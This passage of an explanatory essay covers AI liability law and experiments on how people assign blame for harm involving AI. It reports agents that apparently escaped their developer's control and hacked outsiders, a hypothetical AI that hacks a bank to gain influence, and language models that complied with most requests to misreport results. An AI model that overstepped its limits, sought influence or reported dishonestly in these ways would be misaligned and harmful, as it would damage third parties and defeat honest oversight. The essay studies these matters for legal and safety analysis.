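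Trahan's approach avoids that problem and would also help victims of harm that nobody could foresee. In the second version of the XYZ case, a rule like hers would let the pedestrian win even though the company tested thoroughly. The objection is that a careful company would pay as much for a given accident as a careless one. But the careful company should have fewer accidents, so it would pay less overall.

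### Making developers bear the cost

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case that liability could help prevent loss of control. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers take too many risks because they get much of the benefit from their systems while other people bear much of the danger. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a financial reason to spend more on safety. He favours strict liability for harm from dangerous AI development, partly because courts would struggle to judge how much care is enough when experts don't know.

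Strict liability can affect how many risks a company takes, as well as how carefully it takes them. Suppose a cyber test has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders even after every reasonable precaution, so the expected damage is $500,000. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays none of this, so it might run the test even if the results were worth only $100,000. Strict liability gives it a reason to find a safer way of getting the results, or to run the test only if they are worth more than $500,000.

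The theory depends on victims suing. Hugging Face had a strong complaint but apparently decided against legal action. A company may not want to sue an important firm in its own industry, and a small victim may be unable to afford a lawsuit. Attorneys general can fill part of this gap by suing, but only if they have the time and the evidence.

Insolvency is a more basic limit on liability. If a developer with $20 billion in assets causes $200 billion of damage, it can lose only the $20 billion, so the threat of liability gives it no added incentive to avoid the other $180 billion of damage. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their safeguards, but no insurer could cover an unlimited catastrophe.

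If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no working court in which to sue. Weil proposes making developers pay more for smaller incidents that could have been much worse. If there were one catastrophe for every 1,000 incidents of a certain kind, and it would cause $1 trillion in damages that nobody could collect, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion for each incident. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happened.

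This is ingenious, but a court would struggle to apply it. Nobody knows whether to expect one catastrophe per thousand incidents or one per million, and the punitive damages would differ a thousandfold between those estimates. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If an incident had cost its victim $5 million, an extra $1 billion would be 200 times the compensation. Congress could enact a different remedy, but someone would still have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

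Opponents worry that liability will slow innovation. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission took action against a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency but did not then, objected that punishing a company because customers might use its tool for fraud could turn honest innovators into lawbreakers. His reasoning applies better to a developer whose customers misuse its product than to one that runs its own agents. A stronger argument is economic. If a risky test reveals a software flaw that everyone can then repair, the public gets most of the benefit while the developer pays for any accident, so strict liability could discourage tests that are worth running.

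California has shown little sign of such an effect so far. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, the year AB 316 took effect. This is weak evidence, because AB 316 added no new grounds for liability and investors had not yet seen a large judgment over an escaped agent. Strict liability might worry investors more.

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Liability has some appeal because officials don't have to know in advance which safeguards work, and companies can use cheaper ones if they find them. But it relies heavily on laws that often require someone to have intended or foreseen the harm, and it usually works only after somebody has suffered. Hugging Face would have benefited more from a rule that an outsider must check a test environment before agents start hacking than from the right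 to sue afterwards.

If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The company has accepted a duty to improve its safeguards but disputes that it broke the law.

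## Experiments on who gets blamed and who feels responsible

California can stop a company from blaming its AI in court, but jurors, customers and voters can still blame the AI. Gebru and her co-authors argued in 2023 that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. Psychologists have since tested parts of that claim and also studied whether people behave less responsibly when they hand a task to a machine.

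### A bank robbery with three suspects

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments, each with between 50 and 160 paid online participants in Britain and the United States. All five use versions of a story in which Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen what happened. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

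In the first experiment, participants blamed the AI more than Brown (78 points on average against 45). They also thought the AI was more of a cause (80 against 42) and better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). They thought the loss would have been less likely without the AI than without Brown.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown is a "malicious user" who orders the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asks for money and the AI chooses how to get it. In the most autonomous version, he only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI works out that money would increase its own influence.

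Blame on Brown fell from 87 points to 50 once the AI chose the means. Brown's own conduct also changed, so the drop doesn't prove that describing an AI as an agent takes blame off people. He is a criminal in the first version and at worst careless in the second, so he should get less blame in the second whatever the AI is like. Comparing the two versions in which he is innocent is more informative. The AI was much more autonomous when it chose its own goal, yet participants blamed Brown about as much, at 49 points. This is a lot of blame for a man who only talked about his plans, and some participants may simply have picked a number near the middle of the scale.

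Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI asked Brown for money and Brown decided to rob the bank. Participants gave him 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. Brown had received 50 points for giving the vague instruction, while the AI received 26. People evidently blame AI systems, but they blame a human more for doing the same thing.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the scenarios. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not run enough security tests, and experts said further testing could have revealed the problem. Participants rated how much each party was to blame.

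| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User orders the hacking** | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| **AI chooses the means** | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| **AI chooses the goal and the means** | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| **User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results** | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| **AI chooses the means, developer tested too little** | 36 | 68 | 82 |

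The AI's autonomy didn't protect the developer, which received more blame than the AI in both versions. Participants also judged a developer that ignored its safety test results much like one that hadn't run the tests properly. They thought the first was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), but they didn't blame it more. If the public reasons like this, a company can't improve its reputation by avoiding tests that might produce bad results.

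That conclusion needs some caution. The developer that ignored its results shared the story with a criminal, who may have drawn some of the blame, making the comparison less reliable. With about 80 people reading each version, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference. Carro and Lagnado describe the other developer as having skipped its evaluations entirely, but participants read only that it had not done enough of them.

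When the story in which the AI chose the means included a developer, blame on Brown, the user, fell from 50 points to 36, even though he had now gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which gave people a new reason to blame him. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduces blame on the user but not on the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak, since blame on the AI also fell, from 74 to 68, and the two falls did not differ significantly.

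The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the robbery and a second program that carried it out. Brown's blame dropped to 28 points, although his part in the story had not changed and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of blame. This resembles the problem of many hands. Adding contributors seems to make each human involved look less important, even when the new contributors are software.

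Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI chose the crime. But the ratings can't show that this blame is fair, which is what Matthias denied. The developer in these stories was also careless both times. An experiment on whether people will accept that nobody is to blame would need to describe a developer that had tested its system thoroughly.

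### Giving the AI a name and a dog

None of those stories gave the AI a personality, and giving it one is closer to what Gebru and her co-authors were worried about. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) examined whether people who see a human-like mind in an AI system blame it more and blame the humans less. She begins with an incident at Stanford Medical Center in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors were included in the first round of Covid vaccinations. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a very complex algorithm, and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks".

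In her first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents like this one and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility between four parties. On average they gave 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. They also rated how much mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about three fewer for the company.

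That is only a correlation, so Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people saw in the AI. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, owns a dog and counts *Star Wars* as his favourite film. Others read about the same software without these details. This time participants rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI more (3.0 against 2.4), but they did not blame the company less. Their average rating for the company was slightly higher (6.0 against 5.6), though the difference could be due to chance.

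In a third study, Joo again asked participants, 101 in all, to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility, this time for showing violent videos to a small child. An AI named Tony, described as playing the guitar, got 10 per cent, while an AI without a name got 6. The company's share was 23 per cent when the AI was Tony and 29 per cent when it had no name. The difference in the company's share was barely significant by the usual standard, and only in a test for a change in the predicted direction.

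The company therefore benefited only when participants had to take blame from one party to give it to another, as the Miami jury did in the Tesla case. Joo warns that her results depend on how she measured blame. The results partly support Gebru and her co-authors, because human-like descriptions do make people blame the machine more, but they don't establish that companies are blamed less as a result. The way blame is measured matters because some courts divide fault into percentages, and a company would gain if a jury could assign part of the total to its software.

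Joo collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People who now talk to chatbots every day might see more of a mind in them, or might have learned to see less.

The philosopher Louis Longin and his colleagues asked people to judge driving incidents in which an AI assistant had helped the driver. Dolan (2023) reports in *Held responsible, yet mere tools* that participants regarded the assistants mainly as tools but still held them partly responsible. They did not share out responsibility in this way when the driver had used an instrument without AI, according to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment in which people gave a robot more blame or credit if it acted autonomously, although its autonomy had not directly contributed to the task.

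### Excusing oneself

The participants in these experiments judged strangers and had nothing to lose, unlike a company explaining its own accident. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) ran three studies with a total of 1,259 people to test whether people emphasize an AI's role more when they themselves are at fault.

In one study, participants imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner set it to "Assertive" mode. The owner was either the participant or somebody called Alex, and the car did exactly the same thing in both cases. The differences in judgement were small. On a scale from −50 (worst) to 50 (best), participants judged themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0. They also thought the car had slightly more agency when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7).

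A later study produced a larger effect. Participants imagined asking an AI adviser called Delphi about the ethics of keeping $8 when dividing $10 with a stranger, and then making that split. When Delphi had called the split ethical, people judged themselves less harshly than another person (−11.6 against −20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9). So people used the AI's approval mainly to excuse themselves, and they lost that excuse when it disapproved.

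Dong and Bocian conclude that people transfer moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. They did not measure this transfer directly. In the Tesla study they used the car's perceived agency as a stand-in for its responsibility, and in the Delphi study they assumed that participants could pass on responsibility if the AI had approved. They also did not include a human adviser for comparison. A friend's approval might have been just as good an excuse for keeping $8, in which case the bias would have little to do with AI.

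If managers at AI companies share this bias, they may sincerely blame the machine for an accident with their own product but blame carelessness for an accident with a rival's. However, none of the participants in these studies were in that position, and all of them only imagined doing something wrong.

### Cheating through a machine

The evidence about what people do when they delegate is stronger, because participants in those experiments could cheat and keep the money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch ten rolls of a die on a screen and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents, 25 more than someone who reported honestly.

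In the first study, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them. The results differed greatly depending on how participants instructed the program.

| Way of reporting | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a machine** | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| **Rules** | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
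| **Examples** | Trained the machine on one of three sets of sample reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
| **A goal** | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A person who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine, for example, to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, she can ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport anything. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as liars. The manager in the hospital case gave a similar instruction when she asked the agent to cut costs without saying how.

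The finding that only 15 per cent of people were honest probably exaggerates how many meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues got the same pattern when they changed the dial's labels and when they compared the numbers reported, but careless settings would have raised those numbers too. Carelessness less easily explains the fall from 95 to 75 per cent, because a person who wrote a dishonest rule had to spell out the lie.

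In a second study, 801 participants chose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of which method of giving instructions they were offered, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study.

In a third study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. Only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of machines than of human helpers. In a fourth study, participants' earnings were subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and human helpers to declare 85 per cent. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from delegating with a vague goal, which people can also do with employees.

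The human and AI helpers differed far more than the instructions they received. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. A business that replaces its staff with AI agents may thus lose a check it never had to design, namely employees who refuse to cheat. Developers can partly restore this check. The most effective method was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction. Most of the models still cheated in the die game after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The exact rates are out of date because newer models have replaced the four that Köbis and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

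Customers may not reward developers who build in such refusals. In a supplementary study, people who could choose a helper based on its record preferred dishonest helpers, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

These experiments measured what people did and provide much less evidence about how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. Someone who turned the dial towards profit may have felt innocent, or felt guilty and done it anyway.

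Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which members of a group must pay enough into a common fund or risk losing the money they have kept. Players who handed their decisions to programs were more cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives one explanation, that a program commits its user to a plan before the other players can provoke the user into abandoning it. In another experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly let a language model play for them often did so, but this did not significantly change payoffs. A program can help or harm by doing what its user might not do in person, such as keeping to a generous plan or lying.

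### Drivers who accept responsibility but stop watching

People can also behave less responsibly without any wish to cheat. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (Titah, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes research on what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over in an emergency. They generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but how much they felt in control had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

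Titah uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's term "sense of responsibility" for the habit of thinking ahead about consequences. Drivers seem able to lose that habit and still believe they are responsible. The study measured people's intentions, and they might behave differently on a real road. Still, the result fits what George McGee told the Miami court about trusting his Tesla to brake.

In four experiments, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*). This supports Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. It also means that a company can increase the blame its users receive by adding an override that won't help them in an emergency.

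### The missing experiment on developers

Most participants in this research were members of the public who read a few paragraphs or played games for small sums. Their answers are relevant to AI companies in one respect, because jurors are also members of the public. Carro and Lagnado chose their subject partly because legal judgements about causes often rest on common sense. But a jury hears disputed evidence, sometimes for weeks, and has to reach a verdict together. The delegation experiments studied users rather than developers. Someone who lies for 25 cents might not lie for a bonus if she could be fired for it, or the larger sum might tempt her more.

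No published experiment seems to have tested how developers behave under different liability rules. Interviews record what developers say about their responsibilities, which may not match what they would do if their employer had to pay for an accident. Researchers could test this by giving software teams a budget to divide between new features and safety tests, and varying who pays when the product fails.

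For now there are only theoretical predictions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of companies that build products on another firm's AI model. In it, making the AI provider liable has two opposing effects. Liability makes each safety improvement more valuable, because the improvement prevents costs that somebody would have to pay. But it also makes the products more expensive, so companies sell fewer and gain less from making them safer. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety costs involved. In one version of the mathematical model, the provider raises its fees to cover its liability, and nobody spends more on safety than before.
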